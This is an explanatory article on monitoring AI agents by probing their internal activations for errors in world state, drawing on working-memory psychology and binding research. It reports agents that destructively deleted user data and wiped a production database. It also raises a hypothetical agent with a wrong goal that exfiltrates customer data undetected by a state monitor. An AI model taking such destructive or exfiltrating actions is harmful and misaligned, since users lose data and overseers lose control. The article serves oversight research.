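# Reading an AI Agent's Internal World State to Catch Errors Before It Acts

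## What an agent has to know about its surroundings, and what a monitor would read

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, issues an action such as a shell command or a file edit, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Companies let such agents write software, administer servers and manage databases, where a wrong command can permanently destroy data. Some of these commands are wrong because the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. For example, it may delete the only copy of a file, acting as if a second copy from earlier in the job still existed.

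Researchers can sometimes read facts about a situation from a language model's internal computations. A monitor could therefore estimate what an agent's model represents about its environment just before each action runs, and hold the action back if something is wrong. This works only if the model represents its environment in a form the monitor can read, and if that representation affects what the agent does next.

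### The loop and the world outside it

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's software agent, runs. An ordinary program, the harness, connects the model to the computer. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model responds with more tokens, which form either a message to the user, ending the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the history each time, so the prompt contains all the information the model has about this particular job.

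Anthropic describes the same cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK lets developers install a hook, which is code that runs before a tool call and can block it. If the hook blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. Commercial software therefore already has a place to put a monitor, but an ordinary hook has access only to text. Reading the model's internals requires access to the machine that runs the model, which the provider has and most customers don't.

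The world state is the set of facts about the environment that are true at a given step: which files exist, which version of a program is running, whether a door in a game is open. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write the relation between state and action as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Given the current state $s_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state and returns an observation, possibly with some randomness. The agent receives the observation but not the state itself. For example, a command that deletes report.txt may print nothing informative, but the file is gone, and an attempt to open it many turns later will fail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that because the true state is mostly hidden, an agent needs an internal belief about it, and a way to update that belief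 as observations arrive, to behave competently.

Actions have preconditions, facts that must hold for the action to have its intended effect. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (2024) points out that an agent can issue a legal action whose preconditions are unmet. Often this is harmless because the command fails with an error message and the agent tries something else. The danger comes from commands that run without an error even when a precondition is false. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* (2025) records a user's report that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder, failed, and went on moving files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one of them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (August 2026) relays a developer's account of an agent that mistook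 his profile folder for a misplaced backup and deleted it. Each account comes from a single user, and neither includes a record of what was happening inside the model.

In a hypothetical case, an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database table to a new one. At step 6 it saves a backup of the old table to a file. At step 19 the disk is nearly full, so the agent deletes the backup to free space, and the command prints nothing. At step 31 it prepares to drop (erase) the old table. The database will accept the command whether or not the backup exists, but dropping the table is safe only if it does, because otherwise there is nothing to restore from if the new table turns out to have missing or garbled rows.

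### Three places where the state can live

The first is the text of the context, which is everything in the prompt at a given moment. By step 31, the migration agent's context contains a line from step 6 reporting a finished backup and a command from step 19 deleting that backup. The step 6 line is now a stale value, a fact that was true and no longer is. Nothing marks it as stale, so the agent has to work that out from the later command, much as a person following a story has to update what psychologists call an object file, a temporary mental record of one object and its changing features.

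Text also gets lost. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query, and when a long job approaches that limit the harness compacts the history, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this process. Facts about the environment can be lost the same way. If a summary at step 25 keeps "backup made" and leaves out the deletion, the written state is false, and even an agent that read it perfectly would drop the table. Even before the limit, a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, a decline that *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes as "context rot".

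A developer can instead keep the state in an external record, outside the conversation. Long and colleagues do this in a system that simulates software environments for other agents. The system stores what is currently true separately from the log of what happened, and a harness checks each proposed change against a set of rules before committing it. A missing entry counts as unknown, which is sensible because the lack of an entry for a backup doesn't show that the backup is gone. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, builds a small record of this kind into the database itself. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that each database stores a marker that identifies the exact version of its structure, and a migration will not run if the marker does not match its declared starting point. The weakness of any such record is that it holds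 only the fields somebody thought to include. An agent that never consults the record can also be wrong even when the record is right.

The remaining place is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. A monitor of the kind described above would read these activations.

### What happens inside the model

GPT, Gemini and Claude are all transformers, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which fetches information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a second part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part reads the current vector and adds its result to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, which *Language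 Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) likens to a shared communication channel between the components. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so recording the stream after every layer yields about 131,000 numbers per token. The paper also explains that researchers often read at the end of the prompt because attention runs only backwards, so only the last position has access to the whole context. In the migration, the model can combine information about the backup from steps 6 and 19 only at a position after step 19, and the result has to reach the end of the prompt to affect the next token.

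Unlike the two other stores, activations keep no lasting record of events. The model computes them from the text in its context, and the activations for a passage drop out of use once that passage leaves the prompt, even though providers save and reuse parts of the computation to cut costs. If the deletion at step 19 is no longer in an agent's context, the agent cannot recover it by introspection.

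### Reading one fact with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs the probability that some fact holds. With $h_1, \dots, h_d$ for the numbers in the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, the formula is

$$p = \sigma(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight in $w$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and applies the logistic function $\sigma$ to the sum to get a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. To train a probe for "the backup exists", a researcher would collect many runs in which the true answer is on record, save the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token before each tool call, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ matches the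 answers. This doesn't change the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on runs not used for fitting. Researchers usually train and test a separate probe for each layer, as in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026).

The probe is only a weighted sum because, as Andreas (2024) explains in *Language Models as World Models*, a large neural network might learn to work out the state of the world from the text on its own, and its success would reveal little about the language model. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it recovers a fact, the language model already represented that fact in a simple form. Andreas also reads the state one proposition at a time, such as whether the door is locked, because a whole world state is too complicated to read at once. Even a simple probe can pick up something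 that is only correlated with the fact, so researchers compare it against controls such as random labels.

Two recent papers apply probes to agents. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a text-based grid game in which an agent must fetch a key to get through a locked door. Their linear probes for "has the key" and "the door is open" each take 8,640 inputs, 2,880 from each of three tokens. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) uses a logistic probe to read whether the output of one tool call supplied an argument of a later one. This is a fact about the agent's own history, so it is a little closer to the backup case.

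A state probe predicts a fact about the environment, and its output is called the decoded state. An error probe has the same form but predicts whether the agent's next action is wrong, without identifying which fact is mistaken. A decoded state of 0.97 for "the backup exists" is an estimate of what the model represents, so the backup may still be missing from the disk.

A monitor needs a threshold to turn such numbers into alarms. Suppose a detector scores five tool calls, giving the two harmful ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the three harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one of the two harmful calls, a true-positive rate of 50%, and flags one of the three harmless calls, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both harmful calls at the same false-alarm rate. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes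 a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In this example, the harmful call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't reflect how rare harmful calls are. If 10 in 1,000 destructive commands are based on a mistake, a detector that catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5% will stop 9 bad commands and about 50 good ones.

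### Three causes of a bad action

Suppose the agent does drop the table at step 31. Okcu and colleagues separate three explanations for a failure like this, all of which produce the same command. The agent may represent the state wrongly, with activations that encode a backup that no longer exists. It may represent the state correctly, but that information may not govern its choice. Or its goal may be wrong, so that its preferences favour a bad outcome, such as a finished migration that leaves data unrecoverable. They use "belief" and "preference" as names for things they measure and don't claim that agents have humanlike minds.

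A state monitor can miss an error caused by a wrong representation, although this seems to be the case it is made for. Suppose a command requires a backup to exist, and the agent represents the backup as existing when it doesn't. The decoded state matches the precondition, so a monitor that compares only these two would let the command run. To catch the error, it needs a second source of information about the world, either an external record or a direct check of the disk.

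There is no good reason to use decoding for the backup, since a file check at step 31 settles the matter with almost no effort. According to Madden, Prisma's tool makes this kind of direct check, querying the database before each migration step to confirm that it is in the expected condition and again afterwards to confirm the result. Madden is describing his own company's product, and he concedes that no tool can stop a process with the right credentials from opening a raw connection and running arbitrary commands. Such checks also cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down in advance. Decoding could help with the rest by showing which assumption an action rests on, so that the monitor can check it.

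A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the possible causes of an agent's error apart afterwards. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent ran a Prisma migration command with the address of his live database in the slot for a disposable one. Prisma wiped all 22 tables. The agent may have represented the address as that of a test database, represented it correctly and used it anyway, or not known that Prisma empties whatever database is in that slot. In the last case, a probe for the database's identity would have shown nothing wrong, because the mistake was about how the tool behaves.

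The monitor has a better chance of catching the error when the agent represents the state correctly but fails to use it. If the decoded state is "no backup" and the action requires one, the monitor can detect the contradiction without checking the disk. Such cases occur, at least on a small scale. In three games that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) finds that some models encode the direction of a causal relation but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers.

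A wrong goal can trigger the same alarm. An agent that values finishing a migration over keeping data recoverable also represents "no backup" and issues the drop. The monitor would be right to stop it, but its reading wouldn't show why the agent issued the command. Other wrong goals produce no error in the agent's world state. If the agent sets out to copy the customer table to a stranger's server, it can be right about every file, address and password, with every precondition met, and a state monitor would detect no error.

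## Object files and the limits of human working memory

An agent that deletes a backup and later acts as if it still exists has lost track of one object among many. People make the same kind of mistake, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how many objects a person can follow or remember at once and what goes wrong beyond that number. If language models keep track of things in a similar way, they should make similar errors, each of which researchers can test for separately.

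### Following one object

In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs explained the idea of an object file using a crowd that sees a shape in the sky. The crowd takes it for a bird, then a plane, and finally recognizes Superman, but believes all along that it is watching one thing. According to *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object*, the visual system creates a file of features when it first encounters an object. Attending to the object later triggers "reviewing", an automatic process that can bring those features back.

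Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs looked for such files with letters in moving frames. Typically, a person sees two frames, such as a square and a triangle, with a different letter in each. The letters vanish and the empty frames glide to new places. A single letter then appears in one frame, and the person names it as quickly as possible. People are slightly faster when the letter first appeared in that frame than when it first appeared in the other one. Psychologists call this difference the object-specific preview benefit. The record of the letter seems to move with its frame, since the person has just seen the letter in both cases, which rules out familiarity as the explanation, and the frames have moved, which rules out location.

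For this to work, the visual system has to decide which earlier object a new appearance belongs to. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) call this a correspondence problem and point out that an error could lead someone to follow the wrong car to the wrong destination. The philosophers Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) argue in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference* that people solve it mainly by using an object's history in space and time. Their example is a pair of identical red squares, which a viewer can treat as two things only because they are in different places.

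### Following several identical objects

In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) built a task in which people could identify the targets only by their history. Seven students watched ten identical plus signs, and between one and five of these flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. The flashing stopped and all ten signs moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds, while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. At some point a square flashed over one sign, and the students had to press a key only if that sign was a target. With five targets, they responded correctly to 85.6% of the flashes over a target. As the number of targets grew, they missed more of these flashes and responded more slowly.

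A person might manage this by checking the targets one at a time. They would remember a list of positions, move their attention to each in turn, assume that the nearest sign is the target, and update the list. But each position goes out of date between checks. If another sign is now closer to it than the target is, the person follows the wrong sign from then on.

Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to defeat this method, with four targets among eight fast objects that always stayed close to one another. They calculated that one-at-a-time checking would succeed at most about 40% of the time, even on assumptions that favoured it. Eleven students identified 87% of the target flashes. Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that vision has a small number of pointers that work in parallel, each following one object as it moves. Other researchers have since proposed that the number of pointers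 has no fixed limit, and that people lose targets because tracking one object suppresses the objects near it.

### About four items

Tracking depends on objects staying in view, whereas working memory keeps a little information ready for use after its source has gone, usually for a few seconds. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) describes the best-known test of visual working memory, a 1997 experiment by Steven Luck and Edward Vogel. People saw between 1 and 12 coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank interval of 0.9 seconds, the squares came back, either unchanged or with one in a new colour, and people had to say whether a colour had changed. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.

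Luck and Vogel also showed people bars that differed in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap. People remembered all four features of each bar as easily as one, so they could remember sixteen features across four bars. The limit therefore seemed to apply to whole objects, much as object-file theory would suggest.

Cowan collected evidence for a similar limit in many other tasks. In one of his own experiments, adults played a picture game while ignoring digits read out over headphones. When the game stopped without warning and they had to report the latest list, they put about 3.5 digits in the right position, however long the list was. He concluded that people can hold three to five chunks on average. A chunk is a group of things strongly linked in long-term memory. For example, "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters but only four chunks for someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and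 IRS.

The limit appears only when people cannot rehearse the items or combine them into bigger chunks. Cowan also excluded tasks in which people must keep revising what they remember, because revising may itself take up storage. An agent that creates, moves and deletes files for an hour is doing something much closer to those tasks than to remembering coloured squares after a single glance.

### Calculating capacity

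In a single-probe test, only one item comes back, and the person says whether it has changed. Researchers estimate capacity from two numbers: the hit rate $H$, the share of changed items that the person calls changed, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of unchanged items that the person calls changed. Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2011), in *How to measure working memory capacity in the change detection paradigm*, derive the formula from a simple model. A person who can hold $K$ of $N$ items has the probed item in memory with probability $K/N$, and then always answers correctly. Otherwise the person knows nothing about the item and guesses "changed" with probability $u$. This gives

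$$H = \frac{K}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)u, \qquad F = \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)u$$

Subtracting $F$ from $H$ removes the guesses and leaves $K/N$, so

$$K = N(H - F)$$

For a person shown six squares, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15, $K = 6 \times 0.65 = 3.9$. Under the model, this person had no record of the probed square on 35% of trials and guessed "changed" on about 43% of those.

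This formula doesn't apply when the whole display comes back and any item may have changed. In that case the result has to be divided by $1 - F$, which for the same two rates gives 4.6 instead of 3.9. An estimate also can't exceed the number of items shown, so a person with a capacity of five scores at most four on a display of four. One recent study, *Task-irrelevant abrupt onsets differentially impact value-related orienting and maintenance*, averaged $K$ over displays of three, six and eight squares and found a median of 3.16, with individuals ranging from 1.78 to 4.89. The displays of three will have lowered the scores of anyone who can hold more than three.

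Lapses of attention can also distort estimates of capacity. Rouder and colleagues mention an experiment in which all 23 participants made at least one error in 180 trials with two items. Taken literally, the model would imply that everyone's capacity was below two.

### Slots or a shared resource

The model behind the formula treats memory as a fixed number of slots, and an item without a slot leaves no trace. The main alternative treats memory as a limited resource shared by all items, so each additional item makes the memory of the others less precise.

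Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck defended the slot theory in 2008 with a task in which people picked the remembered colour from a continuous wheel, which showed how far off each answer was. As displays grew from three items to six, people gave more answers that looked like random guesses, but the remaining answers stayed about as precise. In the same year, Paul Bays and Masud Husain found that precision fell steadily with each added item, starting with the second, and did not change abruptly at four. People also remembered an item more precisely when they were attending to it. Wei Ji Ma, Husain and Bays argued in a 2014 review that researchers should measure the quality of memories instead of counting them. Rouder and colleagues note a drawback of resource theories, which is that they provide no single number for capacity. Bays and Husain's version needs two parameters.

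Another way to choose between the theories is to vary how willing people are to answer "changed". In the slots model this affects only guesses, which add equally to hits and false alarms, so plotting hits against false alarms gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Rouder, Morey and colleagues found such lines in *An assessment of fixed-capacity models of visual working memory* (2008).

Williams, Robinson and colleagues disagree in *You Cannot “Count” How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory* (2022). They asked people to rate their confidence in each answer and got the curved plots expected if memories vary continuously in strength. They then changed only how willing people were to give one of the two answers, and $K$ rose by roughly 30% although memory had not improved. They argue that the earlier experiments covered too narrow a range of response biases to settle the matter.

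If memory strength is continuous, a more cautious person with the same memory as the person in the worked example could have a hit rate of 0.59 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The formula would estimate this person's capacity as 3.2 instead of 3.9.

Other results cast doubt on a fixed limit of four items. Luria and Vogel (2011) review two objections to the idea that memory stores whole objects. The idea may not extend to complex shapes, and several studies suggest that people don't store two colours on one object as a single unit. Rensink (2001), in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, reports that people can monitor about four items when they have to detect a change, but only one when they have to detect that something has not changed. "About four" therefore describes performance well for simple items in brief displays, but it gives little reason to expect a sudden drop after the fourth item in other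 settings.

### Competition between memories

Both theories concern how much people can store. Interference theories, which Klaus Oberauer and others have developed, attribute more errors to retrieval. A person remembers an item together with its context, such as its place on the screen or its position in a list. When the person uses that context to find the item, items with similar contexts also come to mind and compete with it. More items mean more competitors, so accuracy falls even if no item has been lost from memory.

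Cowan distinguishes several versions of this idea. New items may overwrite features they share with older ones, neighbouring items may trade positions, or items may be too alike to tell apart at recall. He objects that overwriting makes sense for a list but doesn't obviously explain a limit on squares that all appear at once.

Swap errors are the clearest sign of competition. In a swap error, a person reports a real feature of the wrong item, such as the colour of the square next to the one they were asked about. Bays and colleagues found in 2009 that some of the apparent guesses in colour-wheel experiments were swaps. Cowan notes that when people recall letters from a briefly flashed grid, most of their errors are also location errors.

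His experiment with ignored digits shows a similar pattern. When he gave credit for any correct digit regardless of position, adults got more than 90% right on lists of four to six. Guessing raises this score, since each digit could appear only once in a list. Still, people seem to have kept many of the digits but lost the binding between digit and position.

The N-back task produces the same kind of error with items seen in sequence. A person sees a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters M, B, F, M, the correct answer for the final M is "no match", because the letter two places back is B. The first M is a lure, and a person who answers "match" has remembered the letter but confused its position. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, summarizes findings that people's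 performance falls steeply as $N$ grows and that false alarms are most common on lures just next to the correct position.

### Five predictions for agents

For an agent, the objects are things such as files, tables and servers, and their features include where they are and whether they still exist. The findings about humans lead to five predictions.

1. Accuracy falls as the agent has to track more entities. With four fixed slots, it would stay high up to four files and then drop, so that with eight files the agent would have a record of any given one only half the time. A shared resource or interference would produce a gradual decline. A fair test keeps the amount of text constant, because models also do worse with longer contexts.

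2. The agent swaps attributes between similar entities. If it has backups of two customer tables and deletes one, it may later treat the deleted backup as the surviving one. Wrong answers should then be true of some other entity more often than chance would allow, and similar names should make them more common.

3. Recent or nearby lures intrude. An agent that needs the result of the second-to-last test run should confuse it with the run just before or after more often than with one from much earlier.

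4. Stale values survive updates. In people, older material gets in the way of remembering newer material, which psychologists call proactive interference. An agent that has changed a setting five times should therefore make more errors about its present value than one that has changed it once, and the wrong answers should be earlier values. If each update cleanly replaced the old value, the number of earlier changes would make no difference.

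5. The agent loses an entity's identity when the entity is renamed or moved. People can follow a moving frame because they see it move. An agent may have only one line of text connecting report.txt with archive/final.txt, and if it fails to use that line, it has two apparent files and a correspondence error. The test is whether it still knows facts about the file that it learned under the old name. A comparison run should contain a command of similar length that leaves the name alone.

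A transformer can look back at all the text in its context, which is a strong reason to doubt the whole analogy with human working memory. In Luck and Vogel's experiment, the squares vanish after a tenth of a second, and whatever a person has failed to store is gone. At step 31, the migration agent still has access to the command that deleted the backup at step 19, unless the harness has removed it. Its situation is more like the experiments Cowan left out, in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can refill their memory from it.

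This doubt applies most strongly to the idea of a fixed number of slots, since a transformer doesn't have to compress its history into four of them. It applies less to the predictions about swaps, lures and stale values, because a model with the full text still has to find the right line among similar ones and use what it finds. Gong reports that language models, like people, get worse at N-back as $N$ grows and mistake lures for matches.

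## How language models link entities to their attributes

When an agent has backups of two tables and deletes one of the backups, its model has to link the deletion to the right file. This link between an entity and an attribute is called a binding. Researchers now understand fairly well how language models form bindings in short texts, and their findings affect where a monitor should look.

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activations contain information that the model uses, whereas a probe can only show that the information is present.

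### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to combine a fact from its training, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, with the link between Bob and Thailand, which appears only in the prompt.

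Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks each name and country with a label, which they call a binding ID. Alice and France get one label, and Bob and Thailand get another. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's. They wrote the activations for an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ with label $k$ as

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

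where $f$ stands for the content, such as "Thailand", and $b$ for the label.

If the model adds the label to the content, researchers should be able to change one without the other. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over many prompts, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then used this difference to swap the labels on the two countries. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model almost always gave the other person's country. If the swap had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed between the two countries, with an accuracy near 50%. Swapping the labels on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

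Labels also work outside the task they come from. When Feng and Steinhardt took labels from a task about coloured shapes and used them in a version with three people, the model got 71% right, compared with 33% for guessing. When they made two labels very similar, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, which could be one cause of swap errors. They also found a question-answering task in which the model forms bindings by another method, so it doesn't always use binding IDs.

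*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* later found that the labels mainly encode order, such as "first" and "second". In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that binding IDs developed when the training data were varied enough. Even simple networks without attention showed a sign of the same mechanism, so it may not be unique to transformers.

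### Lookbacks

Binding IDs explain how a model marks a pair but not how it finds the answer later. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the retrieval steps using stories about two characters. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model proceeds as follows:

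1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which here means "first" or "second".
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. These copies serve as an address. Next to them it stores the ID of the drink itself, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer.
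4. Attention matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and brings back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer in its turn, and attention uses it to fetch the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Patching confirmed the last two steps. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from this story into the original one. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea, as expected. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to beer, which answers neither question correctly, because at that stage the last token encodes "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

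Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories for which the model had already answered correctly, so their results describe only successful retrieval.

### Several ways of finding the answer

Labeling entities by their order works well for two entities but less well for twenty. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine three retrieval methods. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. A positional mechanism searches for the fourth pair, a lexical mechanism searches for the pair that contains "Tim", and a reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the word "tea".

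The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention runs only backwards, so the activations at "Tim" cannot include the later word "tea". The lexical mechanism therefore has nothing to match there, and the model needs another way to identify "Tim" as the answer.

To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a second prompt in which Ann comes second and loves pie, with a question about Ann. They copied the activations at the last token into the original run, just before retrieval. The positional mechanism should then give jam, the second item in the original prompt. The lexical mechanism should give ale, which Ann loves in the original, and the reflexive mechanism should give pie.

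With 20 pairs or triples in the prompt, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of the candidate in group $i$ as

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

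Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional target, so nearby groups also gain some score. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the target's position in the list. The other two terms each favour a single group. This model's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the language model's actual output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional model scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability.

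The blurred positional signal could lead models to confuse neighbouring items, as people do in the N-back task. It need not cause many mistakes while the other mechanisms work, and accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. An agent's context is often similar, with a few important facts scattered among long command outputs.

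Real entities also have several attributes at once. A backup file, for example, has a location, a date and a source table. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) found that two 8-billion-parameter models arrange such facts in a grid, with one direction in the activations for the entity and another for the relation. Moving an attribute's activations to another cell of the grid changed the model's answers accordingly. The study used synthetic texts and did not examine entities whose role changes as the text goes on.

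### Two entities on one token

The mechanisms described so far store each binding at the words that describe it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about more than one entity. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters, with four sentences per character, and each description implied one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organized. They then recorded Qwen3-32B's activations in layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of every sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

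They then trained a probe to predict, at each full stop, the traits of all the characters described so far. An ordinary probe would assume that the model always encodes "Alice is calm" in the same way. Theirs has several classifiers, called slots, and learns which to use for which character. With $h_t$ for the activations at full stop $t$, the prediction for character $e$ is

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

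The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each slot $k$ has weights $W_k$ that produce a score $z$ for each of the 15 traits. Each character has a router $R_e$ that sets how much each slot counts, written $\alpha$. The probe adds up the weighted scores and converts the totals into a probability for each trait. On a sentence about Bob, for instance, the router for Alice might give 90% of its weight to one slot while the router for Bob gives most of its weight to another.

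Bogdan and Lindsey did not assign roles to the probe's slots, but during training one slot came to predict the trait of the character that the current sentence describes, and another that of the character just before. With a single slot, the probe averaged 29.7% accuracy over all characters and positions. Two slots raised this to 47.0% and four to 56.3%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The probe was almost perfect for the current character and good for the previous one, but much worse for earlier characters, except the first in the list.

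The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots correlate at only 0.11, so the two slots read nearly unrelated directions in the activations. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared how similar the traits are to one another within each slot. These patterns of similarity correlate at 0.34 between the slots, so the prior-entity slot isn't just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters.

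### What the model uses each slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey next tested whether Qwen3-32B uses this information, with short lists in which Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, and so on through Carol, David and Elaine. One question was who came after Alice. Swapping Alice and Carol in the list changes the correct answer from Bob to David. They copied the activations for the sentences about Bob and David from the swapped list into the original. These sentences are worded identically in both lists, so their activations differ only in what they encode about the surrounding list. The model shifted towards answering "David", so it uses the prior-entity slot to work out the order.

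The slot also helps the model compare neighbouring characters. The researchers asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. It became more likely to say yes when they altered the activations at "cool" to indicate that the previous character was uncool.

The slot made no difference when the model answered direct questions about one character. One prompt asked whether anyone in the list was tall. In the original version, Alice was funny and nobody was tall. In a second version, Alice was tall. Copying the model's activations at Alice's sentence from the second version into the original pushed the model towards "yes", but copying those at Bob's sentence had virtually no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. The model did not use the fact about Alice at Bob's sentence to answer these questions, even though it can be decoded there.

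### The sentence test

If a model can't use the prior-entity slot to look up facts, it should struggle with sentences that require one word to hold two bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by asking what Bob prepares in the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks."

Most readers easily see that the answer is drinks. A transformer processes "Alice prepares" before it reaches the object. It can first connect Alice with the object at the word "food", where it must also connect Bob with food through a different verb. If the model mixes up the two pairs there, it can retrieve that food goes with Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming, but not who does what.

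Bogdan and Lindsey gave models 100 such texts with four questions each. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, often answered wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models from their companies in the test, were the most reliable. A score of up to 75% isn't evidence of success, because a model that stores only one binding per object can answer half the questions correctly and get about half of the others right by guessing.

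Two controls suggest that the shared word causes the problem. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food"). They also did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", because the model can then attach each binding to a different name.

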